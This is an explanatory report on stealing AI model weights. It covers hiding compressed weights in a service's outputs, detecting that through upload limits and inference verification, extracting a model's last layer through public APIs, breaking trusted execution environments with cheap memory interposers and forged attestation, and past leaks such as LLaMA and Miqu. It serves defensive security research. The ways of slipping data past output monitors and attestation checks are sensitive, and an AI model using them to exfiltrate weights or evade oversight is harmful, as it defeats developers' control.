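An intruder who has broken into the servers that run a model still has to transfer the weights out. If the model is a public service, one way may be to hide the weights among the answers that the servers constantly send to customers. Researchers have tested how quickly a thief could do this and how a developer could detect it. Others have tried to work out a model's weights from its answers, without breaking in.

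### How an upload limit slows a thief

A 500-word answer takes about 3,000 bytes, so a one-terabyte model is as large as 330 million such answers. A developer that limits outgoing data can therefore turn a theft of a few hours into one of months or years. The time needed is

time = size ÷ (compression factor × undetected rate)

The compression factor is how many times smaller the thief can make the file. The undetected rate is how much stolen data the thief can send each day without anyone noticing. For one terabyte at one gigabyte a day:

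no compression: 1,000 ÷ 1 = 1,000 days

16-fold compression: 1,000 ÷ 16 ≈ 63 days

100-fold compression: 1,000 ÷ 100 = 10 days

After 1,000 days, free models would probably have overtaken the stolen one. After ten days it would still have most of its value.

An upload limit is attractive because it works even against methods nobody has thought of. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, no thief can have taken more than that. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if nobody notices the intruder.

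A popular service needs a high limit on outgoing data, however. If 100 million people each receive ten pages of text a day, the service sends out about three terabytes daily. A thief who could use all of that capacity would need about eight hours to take a one-terabyte model.

Developers can tighten the limit by reducing legitimate traffic. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning notes from its answers before they leave the protected area. Rinberg and colleagues compress the answers themselves. The sender and receiver each have a copy of a small model that predicts the text, so the sender transmits only the information needed to correct its predictions. On real chatbot conversations, this reduced answers to about 9 per cent of their original size when the researchers had trained the small model on similar topics. On competition mathematics problems, asking for a concise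 rewrite before compression reduced answers to less than 4 per cent of their original size, but this changed the wording.

In the most extreme design, a small model outside the protected area asks a large model ten yes-or-no questions, receives only the answers, and uses them to correct its own work. On three groups of easier tests, the small model solved 23 to 72 per cent of the problems that only larger models had solved before. It solved 19 to 67 per cent when it answered the questions itself, so most of the improvement came from checking its work. Because the large model's answers added little, customers would lose much of what they pay for.

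### Compressing weights for theft

Developers often compress a model two- to fourfold to make it cheaper to run, and the compressed model has to work as soon as it is loaded. A thief can compress the model much more heavily, because they can repair the damage later with further training.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how far an intruder could get in copying a model out of a running service. They assume that the intruder controls the model's server and can read the unencrypted weights, but cannot enter the building. They also assume that the developer inspects outgoing traffic, so the intruder has to hide the weights inside normal-looking answers to accounts the intruder controls.

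Researchers compressed two small open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The original models used 16 bits per weight. The researchers then repaired the compressed models and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Bits per weight | Approximate compression | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | None | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% |
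| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | None | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5% |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 percentage points at 1.15 bits per weight, which Brown and colleagues describe as 16-fold compression. The repair used one billion tokens of text, compared with seven trillion in the original training. A model with random weights scored 25.6 per cent after the same repair, about the same as guessing, so the knowledge came from the compressed weights rather than from the repair.

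MMLU scores understate the damage from compression. The smaller model also became worse at predicting ordinary web text, by more than half the original difference between the two models. Compression damaged the larger model more, perhaps because its repair used only 50 million tokens. At 11-fold compression, it scored below the uncompressed small model, so a thief might have been better off stealing the small model.

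The evidence for 100-fold compression is much weaker. Brown and colleagues compressed Llama-3-70B, a larger open-weight model, 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight, and found that the weights changed little on average. They did not fully test the compressed model, and a small average error does not guarantee that it still works. Judged by average error, larger models were easier to compress, so it might be possible to compress frontier models more than the small ones.

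Compression shortens the theft less if the original file already stores each weight in 8 bits. Reducing that to 1.15 bits makes a one-terabyte file only seven times smaller, so stealing it at one gigabyte a day would take 144 days instead of 63.

### How likely the theft is to succeed

Brown and colleagues also estimate the chance of finishing before the developer notices. If the theft takes T days and the chance of discovery is p each day, the chance of success is

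(1 − p)^T

The example is a model like GPT-4, assumed to have 1.8 trillion weights at two bytes each. The thief controls 200,000 accounts, stolen data makes up a tenth of what they receive, and p is 0.1 per cent. With these inputs, the time the theft takes and its chance of success depend heavily on what the service sends to its users.

| Daily output per user | No compression | 32-fold compression |
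|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days, 0.25% | 188 days, 83% |
| The same plus one image | 118 days, 89% | 3.7 days, 99.6% |
| The same plus 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days, 99.4% | 4.5 hours, over 99.9% |

Compression makes stealing a model through a text service likely to succeed, when it would otherwise be almost hopeless. Adding one image a day speeds up the theft even more than compression does, because images give the thief about 50 times as much room to hide data. Brown and colleagues suggest running the language model on separate machines from those that produce images and speech, so that the servers with the weights send out only text.

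The success rates depend on a guess about the daily chance of discovery. If that chance were 1 per cent, the 83 per cent success rate in the table would fall to 15 per cent. The calculation also ignores that sending more data might make discovery more likely, and that the developer might notice the computing needed to compress the weights. The result for 28-fold compression suggests that a copy compressed 32-fold would be noticeably worse than the original.

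### Three ways to protect the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues tried three defences that alter the weights. The first was extra training to make a model harder to compress. It made the compressed file roughly 3 to 10 per cent larger, which would lengthen a 63-day theft by two to six days.

The second defence repeatedly rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. Brown and colleagues found a way to make one stolen layer usable again with little computation. Recovering a whole model was much harder, so the defence may still cause some delay.

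The researchers considered forensic watermarks the most promising defense. Their watermark records when and where a copy of the model was in use, takes a tenth of a second to add to a layer, and survived a short period of further training. They did not test whether it would survive a deliberate attempt to remove it, and even a watermark that did would not slow the transfer of the weights.

### Checking answers for hidden data

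A developer can also look for stolen data in the model's answers. A filter for strange text can miss data that a thief encodes in the choice between ordinary words. An earlier paper by some of the researchers who worked on compressing answers proposes checking the answers by recomputing them instead.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as a game. An attacker who controls the server running the model receives a random string of bits that represents the weights. The attacker tries to hide the string in an answer so that an accomplice outside can reconstruct it. A checker examines the answer before it reaches the accomplice. The attacker wins if the accomplice recovers every bit and the checker raises no alarm.

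The checker relies on how language models choose words. Suppose a model has written "The cat sat on the" and gives "mat" a probability of 60 per cent, "sofa" 30 per cent and "floor" 10 per cent. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "mat" if the number is below 0.6, "sofa" if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and "floor" if it is higher.

All three words look normal, so an attacker could use the choice of word to send data. But the software calculates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed. If the developer records the seed, a trusted server can repeat the calculation. When the random number is 0.45, the calculation gives "mat", so an answer of "sofa" is suspicious.

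However, honest answers do not always match, because chips round numbers as they calculate and the result can depend on how many requests they are processing at once. The probability of "mat" might come out as 0.5999 in one run and 0.6001 in another. If the random number is 0.6, either "mat" or "sofa" could be an honest answer, and the attacker can choose between them.

For about 2 per cent of tokens in the experiments, an honest run of the model could have produced more than one result. If each of these allowed two choices, a 500-token answer could hide about ten bits, compared with more than 8,000 bits if an attacker could choose every token freely.

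Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, an attacker who avoided detection could use less than 0.5 per cent of the answers' theoretical capacity, so a theft that would otherwise take one day would take more than 200. The limit counts every token that the checker would accept, so a real attacker would probably achieve less. But an attacker might find questions that produce unusually many tokens with more than one honest possibility. The researchers leave this for future work.

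The 200-fold figure compares the method with no checking, but the thief in Brown and colleagues' example already hides only about five bits in each word. A limit of 0.5 per cent would leave roughly 0.1 bits per word, making that theft about 40 times slower. It would still take about 20 years instead of 188 days.

False alarms are harder to judge, because the paper gives their rate as below 1 per cent in one place and as 0.01 per cent in another. At 1 per cent, an honest answer of 500 tokens would contain about five tokens wrongly flagged as suspicious. At 0.01 per cent, only about one such answer in 20 would contain any. In either case, a security team would need to look for patterns across many answers, accounts or machines.

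### What checking costs and what it requires

A model normally generates an answer one token at a time, but the trusted server already has the complete answer, so it can recompute and check all the tokens in a single pass. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that this uses the hardware three to five times more efficiently than generating the answer.

The server also needs to check only a random sample of answers. If 1 per cent of answers contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one. For the same chance of including at least 100 such answers, the server would have to check 12,460. Both numbers are small for a service that produces millions of answers a day. If checking an answer costs a quarter as much as generating it, checking 1 per cent of all answers would add 0.25 per cent to the computing bill. The developer would also have to pay for the separate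 server and for people to investigate alarms.

Checking a sample of answers after they are sent can reveal a theft, but only after some data has left. An attacker who controls thousands of machines might finish before anyone responds. The developer could instead check every answer before sending it, but this would add work and make customers wait.

The method fails if the attacker also controls the trusted server, the records or the choice of which answers to check. This is a serious weakness, because an attacker who has taken over the main servers may be able to reach these other systems too. But the trusted server is easier to isolate, because it does not have to serve customers and needs to send out little more than the results of its checks.

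### Thefts that avoid the answers

Both studies leave out thieves with physical access to the hardware, who could copy the weights to a portable drive or carry away a server without sending anything through the public service. Neither defence stops an insider who can copy the file directly, for example through a developer's laptop.

Backups are another way around the limit. If thieves find an encrypted copy of the weights on a less protected system, they only need to steal the key from the main servers, and the key is small enough to get through almost any upload limit.

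A thief can also use a side channel, which carries information in something other than the content of a message, such as slight delays in some answers. Rinberg and colleagues exclude such channels from their security guarantee and recommend closing them separately, by sending answers at a steady pace and hiding their length. An upload limit is most useful when the developer has blocked the other routes out of the network, as Anthropic has begun to do by default.

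### Working out weights from ordinary answers

A customer can learn something about a model's weights without access to the servers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of commercial models through their public interfaces, the first time anyone had extracted precise information about the weights of a deployed commercial language model.

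The last layer turns a list of h internal numbers into a score for every token the model could write next. The hidden size, h, is usually a few thousand, while there may be 100,000 possible tokens, so the scores cannot all vary independently.

In a tiny model with two internal numbers, a and b, and three possible tokens, the last layer might give the first token the score a, the second b and the third a + b. Whatever the customer asks, the third score is the sum of the other two. After seeing enough answers, the customer can tell that the three scores come from only two numbers and work out how the scores are related.

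The same reasoning works for large models. Carlini and colleagues collected the scores for many questions and counted how many of the scores varied independently. For Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model used as a test, the count stopped rising at 2,048, which is the model's hidden size. The pattern in the scores also reveals the last layer, but not which of many equivalent versions the model uses, since they would all produce the same scores.

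Commercial interfaces did not show all the scores, but some gave the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. Carlini and colleagues used these two features together to reconstruct the missing scores.

Carlini and colleagues worked with OpenAI's permission and deleted the data afterwards. Finding the hidden size of OpenAI's ada and babbage models cost $1 and $2, and extracting their last layers cost $4 and $12. Finding the hidden size of two versions of GPT-3.5 cost $200 and $800. The researchers did not extract the last layers of these two models but estimated that doing so would cost $2,000 and $8,000.

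OpenAI and Google responded by changing their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. According to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), common interfaces now show probabilities for at most 20 tokens at a time. This limit may not hide the others, since Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta wrote in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) that customers of OpenAI's interface could still find the probability of any token.

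### Why the other layers are harder

The last layer is a small part of a large model. In a trillion-weight model with a hidden size of 10,000 and 100,000 possible tokens, it has one billion weights, or 0.1 per cent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for extending their attack to the rest of the model.

Earlier layers are harder to copy because customers see their output only after later layers have transformed it. Those transformations are not simple sums, so the reasoning that exposes the last layer no longer applies. Researchers have recovered complete networks of other kinds, but these were far smaller, and the attacker could choose exact numerical inputs, whereas a language model's customers can enter only text.

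Recovering even the remaining details of the output stage takes a lot of computing. Finlayson and colleagues extracted them from a model with one million parameters and a hidden size of 64, but the computing time for their method grows with the sixth power of the hidden size. A hidden size of 4,096 is 64 times larger, so it would require about 64^6, or 69 billion, times as much computing. They consider the method infeasible for commercial models.

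Two studies from August 2026 made progress on copying feed-forward blocks, which hold a large share of a language model's weights. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, reproduced blocks or parts of blocks from the open-weight models Qwen, Llama and Gemma. In very precise calculations, the copies' outputs typically differed from the originals' by less than 1 per cent. At the lower precision that real services use, the typical error ranged from 0.3 to 4.6 per cent, and no copy matched every stored weight.

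Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, studied small image classifiers. They used 8,193 queries to recover much of a block's structure, then trained a replacement for the block. With the replacement in place, the model gave the same answer as the original more than 92 per cent of the time.

In both studies, the researchers could feed numbers directly into a block and read its output, but customers of a normal service can do neither. Shi and Fu say that working out a block's responses from the model's final answers "remains unsolved".

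Theoretical work has also examined attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) shows that well-chosen questions can reveal attention weights in a simplified model, but reports no immediate practical implications. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) extends the theory to a more realistic form of attention and to a model with a single layer. Frontier models have many layers, and nobody has published a way to recover all their weights through a public interface or proved that doing so is impossible.

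For now, a customer who wants a model's abilities would do better to distil it. The block experiments are more relevant to a developer that splits a model among machines run by different companies. A company that runs the machines on either side of a block could see the block's inputs and outputs, and might be able to reconstruct its weights even though the developer never shared them.

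## Tests of encrypted chips that are meant to hide weights

A developer that installs its model in customers' buildings can keep the weights secret only if the hardware hides them from its owner while using them. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell chips designed to do this. The approach is called confidential computing, and the protected part of the chip is called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Since 2022, however, researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from these chips, often with equipment costing less than $1,000.

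### How a locked model would run

The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to the customer, who cannot read it without the key. The customer then starts the software that runs the model inside a TEE. As the software starts, the processor calculates a numerical fingerprint of it, called a measurement. The processor puts the measurement and the version of its own security updates in a report, and signs the report with a secret attestation key. This process is called remote attestation.

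The developer checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the measurement matches the approved software and that the chip has the latest updates. If all three checks pass, the developer sends the decryption key through a connection that only the TEE should be able to read. The TEE decrypts the weights and the model begins to answer questions. The processor encrypts everything it writes to the server's memory and decrypts it when reading it back.

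The customer still controls the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the hypervisor, which divides one server into several virtual machines. The developer never sees the machine and can rely only on the signed report.

### What current chips encrypt

Intel's older system, SGX, protects a selected part of one program. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, so customers can run existing software with few changes.

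Large models run mainly on accelerators such as Nvidia's, which have their own form of confidential computing. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the Blackwell generation protects weights in the accelerator's memory, on the link to the server's processor and on the links between accelerators. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that Nvidia's H100, from the previous generation, did not encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other H100s.

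Even the newest accelerator depends on the server's processor. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security review of Nvidia's system, explains that a protected virtual machine on that processor holds the sensitive code and data before passing them to the accelerator, which it has full authority to configure. A weakness in an Intel or AMD processor can therefore expose a model that runs on an Nvidia accelerator.

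### How an impostor obtained the keys to 4K discs

Film studios tried this arrangement before AI developers did. CyberLink's PowerDVD, which plays 4K discs on PCs, used SGX to hide its AACS2 keys, the successors to the AACS keys that leaked in 2007. SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes how researchers ran PowerDVD on a PC without recent security updates and used a known flaw to extract the machine's attestation keys. They then took the part of the program that requests disc keys, ran it outside SGX, and signed its reports with the extracted keys. CyberLink's server accepted the reports as genuine and sent the AACS2 keys.

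CyberLink could have refused to serve outdated PCs, but it accepted them so that its customers could watch their films. PC makers took almost two months to release a typical security update, some never released one, and owners had to install the updates themselves.

The same researchers broke Secret Network, a blockchain service that kept transactions private by storing one master key inside SGX on every participant's machine. They bought a cheap PC with a known flaw, joined the network by following its ordinary instructions, and extracted the key, which could decrypt every private transaction on the current version of the network.

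The flaw had been public for eight weeks when Secret Network stopped admitting new machines in October 2022. Anyone who had joined with a vulnerable PC before then already had a locked copy of the master key and could extract the key later. Customers with locked weights could likewise extract the decryption key if their machines stored it. A developer could reduce this risk by making each machine request the key each time it starts, but then the customer could not run the model without a connection to the developer.

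### Cheap devices between the processor and its memory

The 2025 attacks used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which the server's owner already has.

Interposers can reveal secrets because current server processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way every time. Suppose a program stores either "yes" or "no" at one address, and the encrypted versions are 7F and C2. Someone who sees 7F when they know the answer is "yes" can then read every later answer at that address. Intel (2026) acknowledges in a technical paper that an attacker who sees encrypted memory change can build a dictionary that matches encrypted values to the original data.

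A dictionary is of little direct use for reading weights, because each 16-byte block can hold too many combinations to list. The 2025 researchers targeted attestation keys instead. There may be other ways to use the patterns to read weights. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory.

WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used second-hand electronics costing less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that it extracted an SGX attestation key within 45 minutes. The attack worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

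The group then extended the method to DDR5, the current type of memory, in an attack called TEE.fail. *Poster* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The group built theirs for under $1,000 with tweezers and simple soldering irons, and extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that had every security update. They also extracted a different signing key from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors.

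The signatures followed the same general scheme as Sony's on the PlayStation 3, s × k = z + r × d, in which only the random number k and the private key d are secret. Unlike Sony, the processor chose a new k each time, but calculating with it meant fetching entries from a table in memory. By recording which encrypted entries the processor fetched, the researchers worked out k from a single signature. That left only one unknown:

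d = (s × k − z) / r

Battering RAM, an attack by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, redirects memory addresses. Its interposer behaves normally until someone flips a switch, then sends requests for protected addresses to locations the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). The device cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. It let the researchers read and change memory protected by SGX, and it also worked against SEV-SNP, though only with DDR4.

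Manufacturers weakened the encryption to protect more memory. The earlier version of SGX, for PCs, encrypted data differently on every write and could detect when old data had been put back in memory, but it covered only 512 megabytes. The server version covers up to a terabyte without either protection, which Chuang and colleagues call a step back. Large models need the server version's larger protected memory, so they have to use its weaker encryption.

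### Why one stolen attestation key is enough

The manufacturer's certificate shows that an attestation key belongs to a genuine chip, but not that the key is still being used on that chip. An attacker who copies the key to an ordinary computer can sign a false report describing approved software on a fully updated chip, and receive the decryption key on an unprotected machine. The WireTap researchers, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), said a stolen key lets a hacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware".

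Chuang and colleagues also got past Nvidia's checks without breaking an Nvidia chip. They presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and made a chatbot interface appear protected while running it outside any TEE.

The thief may not need one of the developer's customers. If the developer sends keys to any genuine, updated chip, a thief who has the encrypted file can buy a suitable server, extract its attestation key at home and use it to request the key that decrypts the weights. The developer can prevent this by accepting only registered chips, which it can identify because the manufacturer's certificate ties each attestation key to a particular chip. The thief would then have to attack a machine with a registered chip.

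A developer could also check a genuine machine and still send the key to the wrong one. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to an encrypted connection, and none prevented an attacker from relaying the report. Sakurai's *TEE Anchor* (2026), however, argues that the stronger of these methods fail only if a private key leaks from the TEE, which Sakurai expects to require a physical attack.

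### The attacks of 2026

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presents an interposer, built from $159 of parts, that works at the full speed of DDR5. It makes the memory discard selected writes without notifying the processor, which keeps using the old contents. The encryption does not reveal this because the old data still decrypts correctly.

The researchers used DDRop on Intel TDX to replace the measurement of a virtual machine they controlled with that of a trusted one. The processor's firmware then signed a report containing the false measurement, so the attack did not require a stolen attestation key, and replacing keys would not stop it. In TDX's default mode, they could also switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, copy its memory in readable form and restore the original data, leaving no sign of tampering. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack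 Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop as the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

Other attacks that year needed no extra hardware. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. With it they could forge attestation reports for any version of the chip's firmware, including versions that fixed known flaws. In XCA's *Mior* (2026), a malicious host interferes with how an AMD chip sets up its memory protection, and can then read and change protected memory or forge reports. Mior requires control of the server's hypervisor and start-up software (Khandelwal, *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*), and a customer who owns the server controls both.

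| Attack | Protection attacked | Extra hardware | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX.Fail (2022) | SGX on PCs | None | Attestation keys, 4K disc keys and Secret Network's master key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | SGX and SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap (2025) | SGX, with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys on Intel, other signing keys on AMD |
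| BadFuse (Shen and Qin, 2026) | SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan | None | The root secret behind attestation |
| DDRop (2026) | TDX, SGX and SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | $159 | Forged attestation and readable memory on TDX, more limited effects on AMD |
| Mior (2026) | SEV-SNP | None | Access to protected memory and forged attestation |

These prices leave out the expertise and months of work behind each attack. But the DDRop team has published its board designs and code, so anyone repeating its attack needs much less of both. None of these seven attacks took the weights of a large language model. However, an attacker with a forged attestation report could obtain the decryption key from a developer that relied on attestation alone.

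### Whether physical attacks can be left out

Intel and AMD replied that they do not claim their products stop interposer attacks. Intel said it had stated this limit in 2021 and would not list WireTap and Battering RAM as vulnerabilities. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for not planning to fix TEE.fail. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that both companies took this position again on DDRop.

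The reply is reasonable for a well-guarded data centre. An outsider would have to take over the server's software and also get someone with an interposer past guards, cameras and locked racks to the right machine. The TEE still protects against the more common intruder, who breaks in only over the network. But chip makers also promote confidential computing as protection from the operator, and the TEE doesn't remove the need to trust the operator. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that a technician could install an interposer in minutes, a supplier could hide one in a server before delivery, and a government could demand access.

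The reply is much weaker when the customer owns the building. The customer can open the server at any time, work on it for as long as necessary, and buy a second one to practise on. Disc players had the same weakness. Chuang and colleagues found the mismatch in real services, including BuilderNet, which handles Ethereum transactions worth millions of dollars a month. BuilderNet relied on TDX so that users would not have to trust the server operators, but those operators could attach an interposer.

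The reply also doesn't cover attacks that use only software, since SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand a malicious host. AMD told Shen and Qin that their extraction of the root secret needed no action because it depended on an older, already disclosed flaw. That is not very convincing, because AMD had designed SEV-SNP's attestation keys so that someone who broke old firmware still could not forge reports from newer firmware, and Shen and Qin forged such reports. A developer can at least refuse to send keys to EPYC Milan processors.

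### Proposed remedies

Checking where a machine is or who runs it is the remedy that needs the least new hardware. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) notes that ordinary attestation does not show a machine's location, and proposes combining it with a signed statement from the cloud provider's own security chip. AMD already offers cloud companies a key that identifies them in attestation reports. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, describe a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner.

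Sakurai's version lets any organisation sign the unique identifiers of its own chips, including those from AMD and Arm. Checking the signature takes about 5 milliseconds, compared with 300 to 550 for methods that use a separate security chip. A developer that releases a key once each time a model starts gains little from the faster check and more from avoiding the separate chip, which can have its own flaws.

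Sakurai assumes that attackers cannot physically reach the organisation's machines. A developer can therefore use a location check to confirm that its weights are going to a trusted data centre. The check adds little if the server is in a customer's building, because it only confirms that the machine belongs to the party the developer is worried about.

A developer can also revoke a compromised chip by refusing it further keys. Sakurai's scheme lets the organisation do this without waiting for the manufacturer, which took months with the flaw that exposed Secret Network. But as with discs, the organisation can revoke a chip only after someone discovers the attack, and doing so does not undo earlier copying.

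Some Intel server processors have an optional mode that stores a short check value with each piece of data and detects many alterations. Intel recommends it against attacks like Battering RAM. The check values take up space that the memory otherwise uses to correct errors, which makes the server less reliable. The mode also cannot detect old data returned with its old check value. With the mode on, De Meulemeester and colleagues could not read another customer's memory, but they could still forge attestation. Intel's table of protections lists none against replayed data in a physical attack, whether the mode is on or off.

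A full repair would require new memory encryption in the processor itself. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not make this change by updating existing chips, and the researchers expect interposer attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Intel plans to drop SGX after its next generation of server processors and to add features to TDX. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* lists protected connections to accelerators, better attestation and encryption that resists quantum computers, with no dates, but none of these features would stop memory from returning old data.

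A tamper-detecting enclosure would deal with interposers more directly, because the AI server inside could wipe its keys before anyone reached the memory slots, as many hardware security modules do. But the enclosure would have to let out a lot of heat, and staff could not replace a failed part without locking the model. A determined customer could also buy several enclosures and learn to open one without setting off the sensors. These attacks were carried out on ordinary servers, so the results do not show how much time an enclosure would add. The Xbox One's record gives some reason for optimism, but an enclosure would not stop a software attack like Mior.

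### A few guarded sites or many customers

In a guarded data centre, a TEE is an extra layer of protection against an attacker. Suppose an intruder has a 5 per cent chance each year of taking over the servers at one site, and then a 10 per cent chance of defeating the TEE. The yearly risk at that site is 0.5 per cent. With three such sites, the chance of losing the weights within two years is about 3 per cent, compared with 26 per cent without the TEE.

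Customers who run the model in their own buildings control the servers and have access to the hardware. Suppose, using invented figures, that one customer in a hundred tries to extract the weights each year and the TEE defeats half of those attempts. With 100 customers, the chance of a loss within two years is 63 per cent. Lowering that to the 3 per cent of the three guarded sites would require the TEE to defeat about 98.5 per cent of attempts. Nothing in the published tests suggests that current chips could come close to that rate against an owner willing to spend $1,000 and keep trying.

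The customers would also use the same few chip designs, so many of them could use a newly published attack, including those who could not have developed it. The developer could stop sending keys to the affected chips, but that would also cut off honest customers until a fix or new hardware arrived.

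## Leaks, thefts and copying of AI models so far

In two known cases, someone who already had a readable copy of an AI company's private weights passed it on, and in a third, an intruder took the files from the developer. None of these people had to defeat encrypted chips. In other incidents, outsiders used a restricted model, took documents about a company's AI systems, or trained their own models on the answers of another company's model.

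### LLaMA, public within a week

Meta announced a language model called LLaMA on 24 February 2023, intending it to help researchers who lacked large computing clusters (Meta, 2023). The model came in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and Meta decided case by case who could download the weights. On 3 March, seven days after the announcement, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Anyone could then get them through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which downloaders also pass pieces of a file to one another. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* called LLaMA the most powerful language model then available to the public.

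The leaker was probably someone Meta had approved. A researcher who posts as shawwn looked through the shared files and found that the leaker had included, apparently by accident, a working link to Meta's server. The server sent data at 220 megabytes a second, fast enough to download all four models (about 236 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter) in 18 minutes.

Meta disabled the link within two hours of shawwn publicising it. shawwn then spent about 90 minutes putting a copy on a commercial hosting service. On 20 March, Meta asked GitHub, a code-sharing site, to remove shawwn's download program (*Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email*, 2023). GitHub applied the request to the project and all its copies, 403 in total. But by then people had been sharing the weights for 17 days over BitTorrent, which GitHub had no control over.

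shawwn expected Meta to be able to identify the leaker by checking the link against its records, since Meta seemed to have made a separate link for each recipient. The link would then have served the same purpose as a forensic watermark. It might have helped Meta punish the leaker, but not get the weights back.

It is unclear how many people had the weights. Meta (2023) reported in July that it had received more than 100,000 requests for access, but did not say how many it had approved. If 1,000 people held copies throughout the first week, and each had a yearly risk of leaking them of about 3.5 per cent, the leak formula gives an even chance of a leak that week. The weights could therefore have leaked this quickly even if the recipients were not unusually careless.

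In June 2023 the leaders of the US Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023) wrote to Meta that it should have known LLaMA would spread widely. They asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model through an API or on Meta's own computers, so that nobody outside the company would have needed a copy. The senators also acknowledged that some research is much harder without the full model.

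Meta told CyberScoop that its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, thought the leak produced the worst outcome, a model still relatively closed to the public but "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out". Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research. In July it released the weights of the next version, Llama 2, to the public, so secrecy no longer mattered much to its plans.

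### Miqu, leaked by a customer's employee

Around 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted a language model with 70 billion parameters on Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. VentureBeat reported that users soon noticed its strong test results and suspected it came from Mistral, a French AI company. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this and said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old model, which Mistral had trained to start working quickly with a few selected customers.

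Mistral finished pretraining the model in September 2023, on the day it released a different model, Mistral 7B, so the weights stayed private for about four months at most, even though they had far fewer holders than LLaMA's.

The leaked copy had a watermark, but Mensch did not say whether Mistral had used it to trace the leak. The watermark did not deter the employee, who may not have known about it. A watermark identifies the customer, but an employee may have much less to lose from a leak than the customer does.

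Mistral had given customers a compressed version, which limited what the leak exposed. The largest of the leaked files was 48.8 gigabytes, about a third of the size of the model at 16 bits per weight. In *Might consider attribution*, a Hugging Face discussion of the leak, users reported that they had already converted the files back to a 16-bit format. This made the model easier to train further but could not restore the precision lost in compression. The compressed model was still useful, and one user was running it on a rented server that cost $30 a month.

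Mensch suggested on the leaker's page that the leaker "might consider attribution", meaning credit for Mistral, but did not demand that Hugging Face remove the files. They were still available on miqudev's page, *miqu-1-70b*, about a year later. Mistral had little to gain from a takedown because it had newer models and a takedown would not have reached the copies people had already saved.

### NovelAI and other early leaks

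NovelAI is a subscription service that generates stories and pictures. In October 2022, within days of it launching its image generator, files stolen from the company, including model weights and code, appeared online. Unlike Meta and Mistral, the company had not given the weights to researchers or customers.

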